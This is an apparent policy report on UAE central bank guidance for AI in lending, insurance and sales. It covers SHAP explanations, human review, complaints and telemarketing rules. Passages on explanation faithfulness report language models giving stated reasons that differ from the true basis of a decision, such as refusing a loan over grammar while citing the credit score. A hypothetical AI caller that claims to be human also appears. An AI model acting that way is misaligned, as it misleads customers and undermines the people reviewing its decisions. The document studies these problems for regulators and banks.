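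φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs (possibly empty) that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those inputs. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when *i* is added. The first bracket weights that change so that the result is the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

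Take an invented applicant and a model with two inputs. The predicted default risk is 10% with no information about the applicant, 22% knowing only debt, 12% knowing only income, and 30% knowing both. With two inputs, each weight is one half, so the contributions are:

- Debt: ½ × (22 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 12) = 6 + 9 = 15 points
- Income: ½ × (12 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 22) = 1 + 4 = 5 points

Debt and income together account for the whole rise of 20 points, from 10% to 30%. The formula averages over both orders because each input's effect depends on which is added first. Debt adds 12 points if it is added first, but 18 if income is already included, since the same debt is riskier for someone who earns little. On its own, debt adds 12 points and income adds 2. The other 6 points come from the combination, and the formula splits them equally between the two inputs.

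Most models can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants and averages the predictions. The result depends on who those applicants are. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) compares refused applicants with people who passed, which fits the question a refused applicant is likely to ask. But the paper cautions that contributions can add up perfectly even if the comparison group is poorly chosen.

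The computing required grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but 20 have more than a million, so the software usually samples the combinations or uses a shortcut designed for the type of model.

### From the numbers to a refusal letter

If the lender in the example refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, it could write:

> We refused your application because our model estimated a 30% risk that you would fall behind on repayments, and our limit is 25%. The main reason was your existing debt, which we recorded as AED 90,000. Your income also counted against you, but much less.

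If the applicant paid off a car loan last month and owes only AED 40,000, they know to dispute the debt figure. The figure is therefore at least as useful as the ranking of the reasons.

The letter should not promise that paying off the debt would lead to approval. The 12% is the applicant's predicted risk when typical debt amounts are used in place of their actual debt, not their risk with no debt. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that SHAP values describe why a model rated someone as high risk, but not which changes would be enough to alter the result. To find that out, the lender has to run the model again with lower debts and see where the predicted risk falls below 25%.

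A sample letter in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) shows how easily an explanation can get mixed with advice. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the letter from SHAP values for an applicant with a predicted risk of 70%. It correctly named the length of the loan as the main reason for the refusal, then advised the applicant to request a loan of about 18 months. That may be good advice, but a lender should test an 18-month loan in its credit model before sending the letter.

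US lenders have long had to give reasons of this kind. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered", according to the official interpretation quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Lenders may not leave out a principal reason, and the US consumer finance regulator confirmed in 2022 that the duty still applies when they use complex algorithms. A UAE lender could adopt the same test voluntarily, because an inaccurate reason may be worse for the customer than none.

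### What SHAP values cannot show

*Managing explanations* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading results among the weaknesses of current explanation techniques. SHAP, one of these techniques, has all three weaknesses in some form.

SHAP values describe how a model uses its inputs, not why people default. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional model on loans from the US platform LendingClub. Its SHAP values showed that a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment. The model had probably learned how interest rates overlap with other inputs, such as the loan's credit grade, so this result is not evidence that charging borrowers more helps them repay.

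When two inputs are correlated, SHAP may divide their contribution between them or give one a positive value and the other a negative one, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). In the UAE, this is likely to affect salary and employer. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs, from SHAP or any other method, can simultaneously reflect the model accurately, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. Rankings were unstable in 68% of the 77 public datasets it examined. A bank could retrain the same model on the same data and find that the main reason for an applicant's result had changed from salary to employer.

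The strongest reasons for a decision tend to be safer to give customers. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, in a model of credit card defaults in Taiwan, the inputs with the most and the least predictive power kept stable SHAP rankings across different versions of the model, while the rankings of other inputs changed a lot. A lender could therefore retrain its model several times and name a single main reason only if that reason stays on top. If two inputs keep changing places, the letter to the customer should present them as equally important.

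**Choice of method.** LIME, another common method, uses a simple formula to approximate how the model treats applicants similar to the one in question. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and SHAP shared only six of their ten most important inputs on a German credit dataset. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) found that the two shared eight of ten on a set of 32,581 loan applications, but ranked them quite differently. Their model had only 17 inputs, so even two random lists of ten would share about six. A firm should choose its method in advance so that it can't pick whichever one gives the least embarrassing reason for a decision.

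SHAP needs a fixed list of inputs and a number to divide among them. A language model that answers only with a probability of default can meet these conditions, though AlMarri and colleagues needed to run the model about 440 times to explain each application. A chatbot's written answer to a question about fees doesn't provide a number for SHAP to divide. Software can estimate how much each word of the question affected the answer, but those estimates don't give the customer a usable reason.

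### Do explanations help customers and staff?

In the largest of these experiments, more explanation made people more confident and less accurate. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, showed 8,860 adults five invented credit decisions, three of them wrong. Participants chose whether to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

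One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use. Another saw only the factors that affected the decision, with the importance and direction of each, much as in a SHAP explanation. Two other groups saw a combination of these explanations, and one of them also saw the exact decision rule. The table gives the first group's result and the other groups' differences from it in percentage points.

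| | All data | Factors that counted | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted that a relevant factor was ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

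Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic made sense. In one case the algorithm rejected an applicant who earned £280,000 a year because it never considered income. People were more likely to notice this if income was on the page.

The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it doesn't show that giving no explanation would be better. The participants also judged invented applicants, whereas real customers know their own finances. But the results support a simple change to refusal letters. Alongside the reasons, the bank could list the main data it held about the applicant, including data that made no difference to the decision.

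People also read things into explanations that aren't there. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit card limit decision, including a SHAP chart. The participants usually understood what a chart showed, but they often filled in what it didn't show with a plausible answer of their own, without realising it. More charts or an ordinary chatbot did not reliably correct them. In a test with 316 people, a chatbot helped when it pointed out what the chart could not support and then supplied the missing information. A bank could do some of this in writing by adding a line such as "This list shows what counted in our decision, not what would change it."

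In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under EU data protection law, even specialists found SHAP charts hard to read, and one expert called such a chart "too difficult for me". Some participants thought customers could use one to find out where to ask further questions. For most customers, words are probably better than a chart.

The evidence on staff is more limited. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) asked people to approve or reject loans with AI advice, and did not establish that explanations made them more accurate. Participants relied more on the AI when its reported confidence was high. However, they were not loan officers, and on average they rated their familiarity with the task at 1.8 out of 5. Experience may not be enough to ensure that people use explanations properly, since Xuan and colleagues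 cite earlier research that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists. A bank that gives its officers SHAP values should test whether this helps them catch more of the model's mistakes.

### Can a language model explain a decision?

A bank can ask a language model to put another model's SHAP values into words, or to explain a decision the language model made itself. Only the first kind of explanation is easy to check, because the bank can compare it with the SHAP values.

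Even so, the explanation can be wrong. Pratama and Tseng gave a language model the four main factors behind a credit decision and told it to write two or three sentences. In the case they audited, the text described three factors as raising the risk when the figures showed that they lowered it. This was one case with a very small model, and the Claude letter about the 70% risk matched its SHAP values fully. But Pratama and Tseng sensibly conclude that careful instructions are not enough and that the bank should check the text once it is written. A program can do this by comparing each factor in the letter, and its direction, with the SHAP values.

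A language model's account of its own decision is much harder to check. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a model approved a $3,064 loan for an applicant with a credit score of 584, citing her low debts and stable job. When the same financial details were written with many grammatical mistakes, the model refused the loan and gave the credit score as the reason, without mentioning the grammar. Many applicants in the UAE write in their second or third language, so a bank there should test whether grammatical mistakes change its model's decisions.

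Larger studies suggest that a model's stated reasons contain real information but are not reliable enough for a refusal letter:

- **General accounts.** AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four small models whether each input would have a positive, negative or neutral effect on three financial predictions. The models' answers matched their own SHAP values for 25% to 57% of inputs on average, where guessing would give 33%. Some mismatches may come from the SHAP values, which were themselves estimates.
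- **Claims about the file.** Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32% of the specific answers, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact. The lending equivalent would be a refusal for a missing payslip that is in the file.
- **Predicting behaviour.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models tried to predict how each would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, but between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong.

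The third result is the most relevant to banks because it covers much stronger models, though none of its tasks was a lending decision. Newer models may do better, but that isn't safe to assume. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of a model's size. Mayne and colleagues saw improvement with size in two families of open models but no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. One possible explanation is that greater size helps weak models but not stronger ones.

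The same model can also give different answers and explanations for an identical input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. If a bank asks a language model in June why it refused someone in March, it may get a new explanation rather than the original one. The bank should therefore save the reasons at the time of the decision.

For high-impact decisions, the most defensible approach today is to produce the score with a conventional model, calculate the reasons with SHAP, and use a language model at most to word the letter. If a bank does use a language model to decide, it can still test a stated reason before sending it. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts, the bank can lower the debts in the file and run the application again. If the application is still rejected, debt may have played a part, but the bank has no evidence yet that it was the deciding reason.

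## Can a customer have an AI decision reviewed by a person?

Under Section 7(c) of the Guidance Note, a customer should be able to request human review "or explanation" of an AI decision. The note is non-binding, so this is not a legal right. A refused loan applicant is entitled to use the complaint process in the CBUAE's binding consumer rules, which produces a written answer with reasons, but that process does not require the bank to reassess the application.

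### Three levels of human involvement

Section 7(a) distinguishes three models of oversight:

| Model | What a person does | Banking example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approves each outcome | A loan officer decides every mortgage application after seeing a model's score |
| Human-on-the-loop | Monitors the system and can step in | A fraud filter blocks card payments by itself, while a team watches the alerts and can release a payment |
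| Human-out-of-the-loop | Nothing directly | Software sorts incoming emails and sends each to the right department |

Firms should limit the third model to low-risk, non-material processes. Decisions on loans and insurance claims are high-impact, so they don't qualify. Pinsent Masons writes that the expected level of human involvement rises with the risk. Hadef & Partners writes that high-impact decisions "require" meaningful human oversight, which is stronger than the note's "should".

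An app that refuses a personal loan within ten seconds is hard to place in this scheme. Nobody can step in before the applicant gets the answer. The bank might still call the system human-on-the-loop because a team monitors refusal rates, but that team can only change the system for later applicants. Unless the applicant can reach a person who can change the result, the decision looks much more like the third model.

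One solution is to let the app approve loans but send every proposed refusal to an officer. An automatic approval can still harm a borrower who can't afford the repayments.

### What Section 7(c) covers

The words "or explanation" could mean that the firm chooses whether to provide a review or an explanation. A bank that read them this way could send every refused applicant a list of reasons without ever reviewing a decision.

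The wording allows that reading, but the context weakens it. The customer makes the request, so the choice most naturally belongs to the customer. Section 4 already covers explanations, so Section 7(c) would add little if an explanation were always enough. Hadef & Partners lists clarification, challenge and human review together, without treating them as substitutes. A firm could reasonably offer only an explanation for a trivial matter, such as a chatbot's failure to find an old statement. For a refused loan or claim, it should offer both an explanation and a human review.

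Customers who do not want AI to decide should have an alternative. Applying at a branch would be one, but only if the officer does more than read out the model's score. A strict alternative would exclude the score, so the officer would need lending rules written by people, such as a minimum period of employment and a maximum share of income that goes on debt. This will be slower than the app, but if it takes three weeks or costs extra, few customers will regard it as a real choice.

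Firms should also tell customers of their right to challenge decisions and correct their data, both of which depend on other rules. Customers can challenge a decision through the complaint process. Article 15 of the federal data protection law includes a right to correction, according to Legal Wires, but the law may not cover banking data.

If the mistake came from Al Etihad Credit Bureau, the national credit bureau, correcting only the bank's own file may not be enough, because the next lender will receive the same wrong figure. A helpful notice would name the source of the data and explain how to have it corrected there.

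### How this fits with opt-outs

Section 7(c) is not limited to high-impact decisions. Read literally, it would let a customer ask a person to review the order in which an app lists savings accounts. A firm can deal with this by matching the depth of the review to the importance of the decision. A two-minute phone call may be enough for a blocked payment, but a refused mortgage needs someone to go through the file.

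Section 4(c) is weaker, because firms should only "consider" offering an opt-out from AI. This is hard to reconcile with Section 7(c), under which anyone who doesn't want an AI decision should have an alternative.

The two provisions can be reconciled if they apply at different times. An opt-out under Section 4(c) would remove AI from the process before the decision. Pinsent Masons compares the opt-outs with those in data protection laws. An alternative under Section 7(c) could come after the decision, with an officer deciding the case afresh if the customer objects. On this reading, a bank could run every application through its model and still follow both provisions, as long as a person really decides the case when a customer objects.

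### From refusal to final answer

If a bank's app refuses a customer's application for a personal loan, the bank must disclose the reason even if the customer doesn't complain. Clause 2.1.1.26 of the Central Bank of the UAE's Consumer Protection Standards imposes this duty whenever a firm rejects a consumer's application, unless the reason concerns financial-crime risks or the law prohibits disclosure. The duty is wider than those on rejected complaints and on finance for small businesses. But the clause doesn't specify how detailed the reason must be, so a bank might say only "you did not meet our credit criteria".

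The applicant can then complain, even if they have never been a customer, because the CBUAE's *Consumer Protection Regulation* defines consumers to include people who may obtain a product in future. The regulation protects individuals and sole proprietors, but not companies.

A complaint is any expression of dissatisfaction that a consumer presents to an employee, in writing or verbally. If an applicant phones the bank, says the refusal was wrong and asks for a person to look at it, the call is therefore very probably a complaint as well as a request under Section 7(c). If front-line staff can't resolve the matter, they must tell the caller about the right to file a written complaint. The same words typed to a chatbot might not count as a complaint, because a chatbot is not an employee, so a bank should program its chatbot to pass such messages to the complaints department.

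The table shows the deadlines for a complaint filed on Monday 5 October 2026.

| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| By Wednesday 7 October | The bank acknowledges the complaint in writing, with a reference number | 2 complete business days |
| From Tuesday 20 October | The applicant may go to Sanadak, the ombudsman unit | 15 calendar days |
| By Monday 16 November | The bank sends its final answer in writing, with detailed reasons | 30 complete business days |

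The final answer must accept or reject the complaint, in whole or in part, and explain how to take it further within the bank. A bank that misses the deadline must tell the applicant why in writing.

The Standards require the complaints department to be independent of the managers of retail operations and able to review escalated complaints independently. This is the closest the binding consumer rules come to human review. But the Standards don't mention AI or require the department to assess the applicant's credit again. The department could confirm that the bank followed its usual procedure and leave the model's decision in place.

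### Sanadak and the courts

Sanadak is an independent body that has handled disputes between consumers and financial firms since 2024. Customers can approach Sanadak before the bank gives its final answer. In the example, the applicant could do so 27 days before that answer is due.

The waiting period used to be longer. Zawya's announcement of the change, *Sanadak reduces response time to financial complaints by 50% boosting consumer confidence*, says the response time fell from 30 days to 15 working days, but then tells consumers to allow the institution 15 calendar days. Sanadak's *Annual Report* for 2025 gives 15 calendar days as the condition for accepting a complaint. This does not appear to change the bank's own deadline of 30 business days.

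A Sanadak officer investigates the complaint with the institution and decides it. An unhappy consumer can appeal to a committee of two judges and three experts, which first proposes a settlement. Article 148 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank* (2025) determines what happens next:

- If the dispute is worth AED 100,000 or less, the committee's decision is final for the bank or insurer, which cannot challenge it.
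- If it is worth more, either side can go to the Court of Appeal within 30 days.

The value of a refused loan for this purpose is unclear. It could be the AED 80,000 the applicant asked for, or only the extra interest they would pay on a loan from another bank.

The applicant could also sue the bank without going to Sanadak, since only insurance disputes have to go before the committees first. But Sanadak does not accept a case that is already before a court, so a customer who wants its cheaper and simpler process would need to try it before suing.

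Sanadak handled 33,742 complaints in 2025. It resolved 12,483 (37%) in favour of consumers and 15,312 (45%) in favour of institutions. The other 5,947 were still active at the end of the year, or consumers had dropped them. Consumers won about 45% of the cases that reached a result. Sanadak doesn't publish separate figures for AI decisions or refused loans, so this is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances. Institutions pay Sanadak a fee for each complaint, which gives them a reason to settle early.

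Sanadak may not hear complaints from many borrowers who were refused credit. It rejects complaints about an institution's internal policies or decisions, including those on risk management and pricing. A credit model is a risk-management tool, so Sanadak may reject a complaint that claims only that the score was wrong, without considering its merits.

Sanadak does accept complaints about refusals on discriminatory grounds, including gender, marital status, economic or social status, and membership of a minority group. It also accepts complaints about losses caused by misleading or unfair conduct. An applicant who suspects discrimination therefore has stronger grounds for a complaint than one who suspects a poor model. But discrimination is hard to prove, because a single refusal shows very little and the useful evidence is in the bank's own bias tests.

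Insurance customers have a clearer way to get a decision reviewed, because an outsider can compare it with the policy. In one case described on its website, Sanadak reviewed the policy of a driver whose insurer had refused to pay for flood damage, and obtained compensation for the driver. The same review would have worked if an AI tool had rejected the claim.

Article 148 gives the committees power over banks and insurers, and the CBUAE may extend that power to other firms. Sanadak already covers 178 licensed financial institutions and 58 insurers, according to its website. Under an agreement announced on 12 June 2026, the World Bank Group is to review how Sanadak works, according to Zawya's *Sanadak to elevate banking and insurance dispute resolution to international best practices* (2026). The review would be a good opportunity to clarify whether an automated credit decision counts as an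 internal decision.

### Does the data protection law give a right to human review?

Article 18 of the federal Personal Data Protection Law gives people the right to object to automated decisions that have legal consequences for them or seriously affect them. News reports attributed this right to the Guidance Note. It probably doesn't help a refused borrower. The law came into force on 2 January 2022, according to the UAE Government's *Data protection laws* page.

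Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) lists three exceptions. People can't object if the automated processing is part of their contract with the firm, if another UAE law makes it necessary, or if they consented beforehand. A lender could easily obtain consent through a box in its app. Even in these cases, anyone the law covers can require the firm to involve a person in reviewing the decision.

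However, Article 2 of the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* excludes personal banking and credit data that have their own legislation on protection and processing. For banks' customer data, that legislation is Article 147 of the 2025 law and the Consumer Protection Standards. Credit information has had its own federal law since 2010, which the decree cites in its preamble.

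The bank has the stronger argument that Article 18 does not apply, though the question appears to be untested. Article 2 excludes a type of data rather than particular topics, so Article 18 does not cover that data. An applicant could argue that the exclusion exists only to prevent overlap, and that Article 18 should still apply because none of the CBUAE's binding consumer rules deals with automated decisions. Hadef & Partners writes that AI systems must comply with the data protection law and does not discuss the exclusion.

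Article 18 probably applies to automated decisions on motor insurance claims, because data about a car accident are neither banking nor credit data. A driver disputing a repair claim would therefore have a stronger claim to human review than someone whose mortgage application was rejected by a model. Medical claims may fall outside Article 18, because Article 2 also excludes health data that have their own legislation.

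Even the driver may find the law difficult to enforce. Firms have six months to comply after the government issues its executive regulations, and it had still not issued them in early 2025.

### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Experiments suggest that people often follow an AI system when it is wrong or biased. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on lending and hiring decisions with 1,400 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study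 highlights a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

Wilson and colleagues found a similar result in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people chose between job candidates of different races. Participants showed little racial preference without AI or with neutral recommendations, but they followed severely biased recommendations in up to about 90% of cases.

Training does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those whose advice was sound.

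Experienced reviewers are better at catching AI errors, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 45%.

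These results apply more directly to the officer who approves each loan than to someone who reviews a refusal at the customer's request. The participants saw a recommendation and had no particular reason to doubt it. A reviewer under Section 7(c) starts with a customer who says something is wrong and may have a document to prove it. That should make errors easier to find, but published experiments rarely test this situation.

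Whether a reviewer catches an error probably also depends on the kind of error. In the UK experiment on credit explanations, people spotted wrong data about an applicant far more often than they noticed that the algorithm had ignored something relevant. A bank's reviewers may likewise be better at correcting a debt figure than at recognising a flawed model.

### What a useful review requires

The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the decision without asking the team that runs the model. But the reviewer still can't approve a loan that would exceed the CBUAE's cap on a borrower's debt burden, even if the score was unfair. A bank should not judge its reviewers by how often they agree with the model.

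Reviewers also need time, and a bank may be able to free enough of it by having staff check fewer decisions. Suppose a lender's model proposes 3,000 refusals a month. If an officer spends two minutes confirming each one, the work takes 100 hours and probably catches few errors. If officers instead review only the refusals that applicants challenge, and 5% of applicants do so, the same 100 hours would allow 40 minutes for each of the 150 cases. The second arrangement is likely to correct more of the disputed decisions, although it does nothing for applicants who never ask for a review. The lender could cover some of them by also reviewing a sample of unchallenged refusals.

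The reviewer should have information that the model lacked. An applicant might send a letter showing that a car loan is paid off, or a contract for a better job. The Consumer Protection Standards allow lenders to consider circumstances such as job security, number of dependants and place of residence. They also require lenders to document the basis of each financing decision, so the reviewer should have a record to start from.

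Correcting the debt figure and running the model again is a limited form of review, because it repeats any error in the model. The reviewer should read the file and the customer's objection and write down a provisional decision before looking at the score. This order could make a real difference, because people who see a recommendation first are strongly influenced by it.

A bank can't use the reversal rate alone to judge whether its reviews work. If reviewers uphold 98% of refusals, the model may be very good or the reviewers may be agreeing with it out of habit. The bank could find out by adding 40 old cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers overturn only 12, they are missing 70% of the mistakes.

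Successful challenges should also help customers who did not complain. Under the Standards, firms must look for the root cause of complaints and correct it without delay. If reviewers reverse ten refusals because the model counted loans that applicants had already repaid, the bank has to fix the fault and should recheck its other refusals.

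## What does the guidance say about AI in marketing and sales?

Under Section 7(d) of the Guidance Note, an LFI should not use AI to target consumers with unsuitable products, pressure them into buying, or market products misleadingly. Its promotional materials and chatbots should meet disclosure requirements. These are recommendations, like the provision on manipulative systems in Section 3(a). But the CBUAE's binding consumer rules already prohibit much of this conduct, and a Telemarketing Regulation issued in 2026 also covers sales calls by AI agents.

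### Misleading with AI and misleading about AI

Section 7(d) addresses firms that use AI to mislead customers. For example, a language model might write an advert for a "free" credit card that omits the annual fee starting in the second year.

A firm can also mislead customers about its own AI. For example, a bank might advertise that its AI "finds you the cheapest loan in the UAE" when the software compares only the bank's own loans. Section 7(d) doesn't address this, but the binding general advertising rules in the CBUAE's Consumer Protection Regulation do. They define advertising to include information about the firm itself. Clause 2.3.2.2 prohibits any representation or omission that is likely to deceive, and clause 4.2.2.4 prohibits using misleading information to claim an advantage over competitors. The bank's advert would probably breach both. A slogan such as "smarter banking with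 AI" would be much harder to challenge because it is too vague to prove false.

### The binding rules on advertising and suitability

The table matches Section 7(d) to the closest duties in the Consumer Protection Regulation and Standards.

| What an LFI should do under Section 7(d) | Closest binding duty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Not target consumers with unsuitable products | Provide suitable options; not lend more than is affordable and suitable | Regulation, 2.2.2.1 and 7.1.2.5 |
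| Not use AI for pressure-selling | Prevent abusive sales practices; monitor for aggressive selling | Regulation, 4.1.2.2 and 5.1.2.9 |
| Not use AI for misleading marketing | Make no false statements in adverts and conceal no important facts | Standards, 2.3.1 |
| Ensure that promotions and chatbots meet disclosure requirements | Ensure that all disclosures are accurate, including calculations | Regulation, 2.1.2.10 |

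None of these duties mentions AI, but the CBUAE requires firms to apply its consumer rules to any new activity or change, which would include a new sales model.

Under the advertising rules, a bank that advertises loan rates "as low as" 5% must state the conditions and the customer's chances of getting that rate. If a pricing model gave it to only 300 of the last 10,000 borrowers, the advert should make clear that about 3% of borrowers qualify. Loan adverts that describe a product's benefits must also carry set warnings about arrears and early-repayment penalties. A bank that uses AI to write 500 versions of an advert needs these warnings in every version, so it would be sensible to put the warnings in a fixed template that the model can't rewrite.

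A bank whose chatbot recommends products has further duties. The Regulation defines "Specific Advice" as a recommendation or opinion, by any method of communication, that seems intended to influence a consumer's choice of product. A chatbot probably gives Specific Advice if it answers "Which card is best for me?", but probably not if it only lists the fees on three cards. When it does give Specific Advice, the bank must document the advice and give a copy to any customer who buys the product. The bank must also present all reasonable options before the sale and not deliberately conceal cheaper ones. Ranking cards by the bank's profit would be hard to reconcile with these duties.

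Clause 7.1.2.8 prohibits lenders from using pay schemes that encourage staff to lend aggressively, but it does not cover AI models. Developers choose what a sales model maximises, and a model trained only to increase the number of accepted loans poses a similar risk to a salesperson paid entirely on commission. A careful bank would therefore apply the same principle to its models voluntarily.

### The Telemarketing Regulation

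The CBUAE issued the Telemarketing Regulation (Circular 3/2026) on 19 February 2026, eight days after the Guidance Note. The regulation took effect on 31 March, and firms had until 29 June to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *Telemarketing rules set for UAE financial institutions* (2026). It is binding, and Article 20 allows the CBUAE to impose financial sanctions for any violation.

CMS's *New telemarketing rules* lists texts, emails, chat boxes, websites and social media among the channels for telemarketing. If a customer-service chatbot answers a question about a lost card and then promotes a loan, the promotion may therefore count as telemarketing, which requires the customer's prior express consent.

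Article 16 deals with automated calls and AI. Firms that use automated dialling equipment or AI-generated communications must:

- disconnect unanswered calls within 15 seconds or four rings;
- connect customers to a telemarketer within two seconds of answering;
- use equipment that produces statistics for monitoring and compliance;
- follow the laws and regulations that apply to AI.

The first rule may be a minimum as well as a maximum. According to Al Tamimi & Company's *Draft Telemarketing Regulation from CBUAE* (2026), the draft requires firms to let the phone ring for 15 seconds or four rings before disconnecting. A dialler that hangs up at 15 seconds should comply either way. The last rule adds little, because firms must follow applicable laws anyway. It probably doesn't make the Guidance Note binding, since guidance is not a law or regulation.

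Under the consent rules in Articles 7 and 8, a firm that asks for consent must record whether the customer prefers a human agent, an AI agent or a robocall, along with their preferred language, channels and products. The firm can't make consent a condition of buying a product. If a customer chooses only human agents, only a person may call them.

It is less clear whether a customer who accepts an AI agent can switch to a person during the call. The draft required firms to offer this, according to Al Tamimi & Company, but neither CMS nor Pinsent Masons lists it among the final requirements. The CBUAE relaxed other parts of the draft, such as the limit on contacting each customer, which went from once a month to at most once a day and twice a week.

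Some of the rules fit AI agents poorly. Telemarketers must complete 15 hours of training in subjects such as ethics and customer privacy, which makes sense only for people. Firms must also give telemarketers standardised scripts, whereas a language model normally composes its own sentences. A firm could resolve this by having the model choose from approved sentences, but the conversation would be less natural.

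Other rules limit the advantage of automation. Firms must not contact anyone who didn't answer an earlier telemarketing attempt. If an AI system calls 10,000 people and 6,000 don't answer, the firm loses more than half its list. Customers can also withdraw consent verbally, and the firm must then stop immediately. An AI agent therefore has to recognise "don't call me again" in every language it uses, because the next call could be a breach if it misses a refusal.

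### A chatbot that misstates a fee

Suppose a customer who owes AED 200,000 on a loan asks a bank's chatbot what it would cost to repay early. The chatbot says there is no fee, but the contract sets a 1% fee, or AED 2,000.

The chatbot did not meet the disclosure expectation in Section 7(d), and the bank very probably breached a binding rule, clause 2.1.2.10 of the Consumer Protection Regulation. The clause requires accuracy regardless of intent, so the bank can't excuse the answer by showing that the language model invented it.

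Clause 5.2.2.4 prohibits a bank from benefiting from its errors. The bank must correct them without undue delay and tell affected customers in writing what went wrong. If the customer repaid early because of the chatbot's answer, the bank would struggle to justify keeping the AED 2,000. The bank could argue that the customer had signed for a Key Facts Statement, a short product summary that must include early-repayment fees. That might weaken the claim for a refund, but the chatbot's answer would still be inaccurate.

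Other customers may have received the same wrong answer, and the bank can find them only if it saved the conversations. The Standards already require compliance staff to use mystery shopping, in which testers pose as customers. The testers could ask the chatbot the same 50 questions about fees every week, in Arabic and English.

### A model that offers costly credit to customers short of cash

Suppose a bank's app offers a cash advance at 36% a year whenever a customer's balance falls below AED 300. Many of these customers would qualify for the bank's personal loan at 9%. Someone who owed AED 5,000 for a year would pay AED 1,800 in interest on the advance, compared with AED 450 on the loan.

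Section 7(d) applies most directly, because the app appears to target people with an unsuitable product. The binding rules don't prohibit offers to people who are short of cash, some of whom may need a loan, but they limit what the bank can do:

| Binding duty | Does it depend on what the bank knew? |
|---|---|
| Not grant credit that causes over-indebtedness (Regulation, 7.1.2.3) | No |
| Monitor for the exploitation of customers' vulnerabilities (Regulation, 5.1.2.9) | No |
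| Not "knowingly" benefit from customers' ignorance or apathy (Regulation, 2.2.2.2) | Yes |
| Not "deliberately" conceal cheaper alternatives (Standards, 2.2.2) | Yes |

A model can learn to show the expensive product without anyone at the bank deciding that it should. The bank could then argue that it didn't act knowingly or deliberately. But it has to monitor for exploitation, so it may be in breach if it never checked. If it checked, found the pattern and left the model running, it could no longer claim ignorance.

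The guidance adds most to existing rules when the customer can afford the advance. In that case, the rule on over-indebtedness does not protect the customer, and the other rules depend on what the bank knew or whether the offer counts as exploitation. Section 7(d) covers how the bank chooses whom to target, even if the customer never accepts the offer.

The Telemarketing Regulation probably covers the app's notifications too. If so, the bank needs consent to send them and, on CMS's interpretation, can send at most two a week, however often the balance falls below AED 300.

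### An AI voice that does not say it is one

Suppose an AI agent calls a customer as "Sara from the bank" and offers a credit card. If the customer had agreed only to calls from people, the call breaches the binding consent rules, regardless of how the agent introduces itself.

If the customer had agreed to AI agents, the answer is less certain. Articles 12 and 13 of the Telemarketing Regulation require the caller to be honest and to state the name of the initiating party, the firm's name, the purpose of the call and the customer's right to complain. CMS doesn't list a duty to disclose that the caller is an AI agent. Under the Guidance Note's transparency provisions, the bank should still tell the customer, but those provisions are not binding. Article 12 prohibits false claims, so an AI agent would breach it by telling a customer who asks that it is human.

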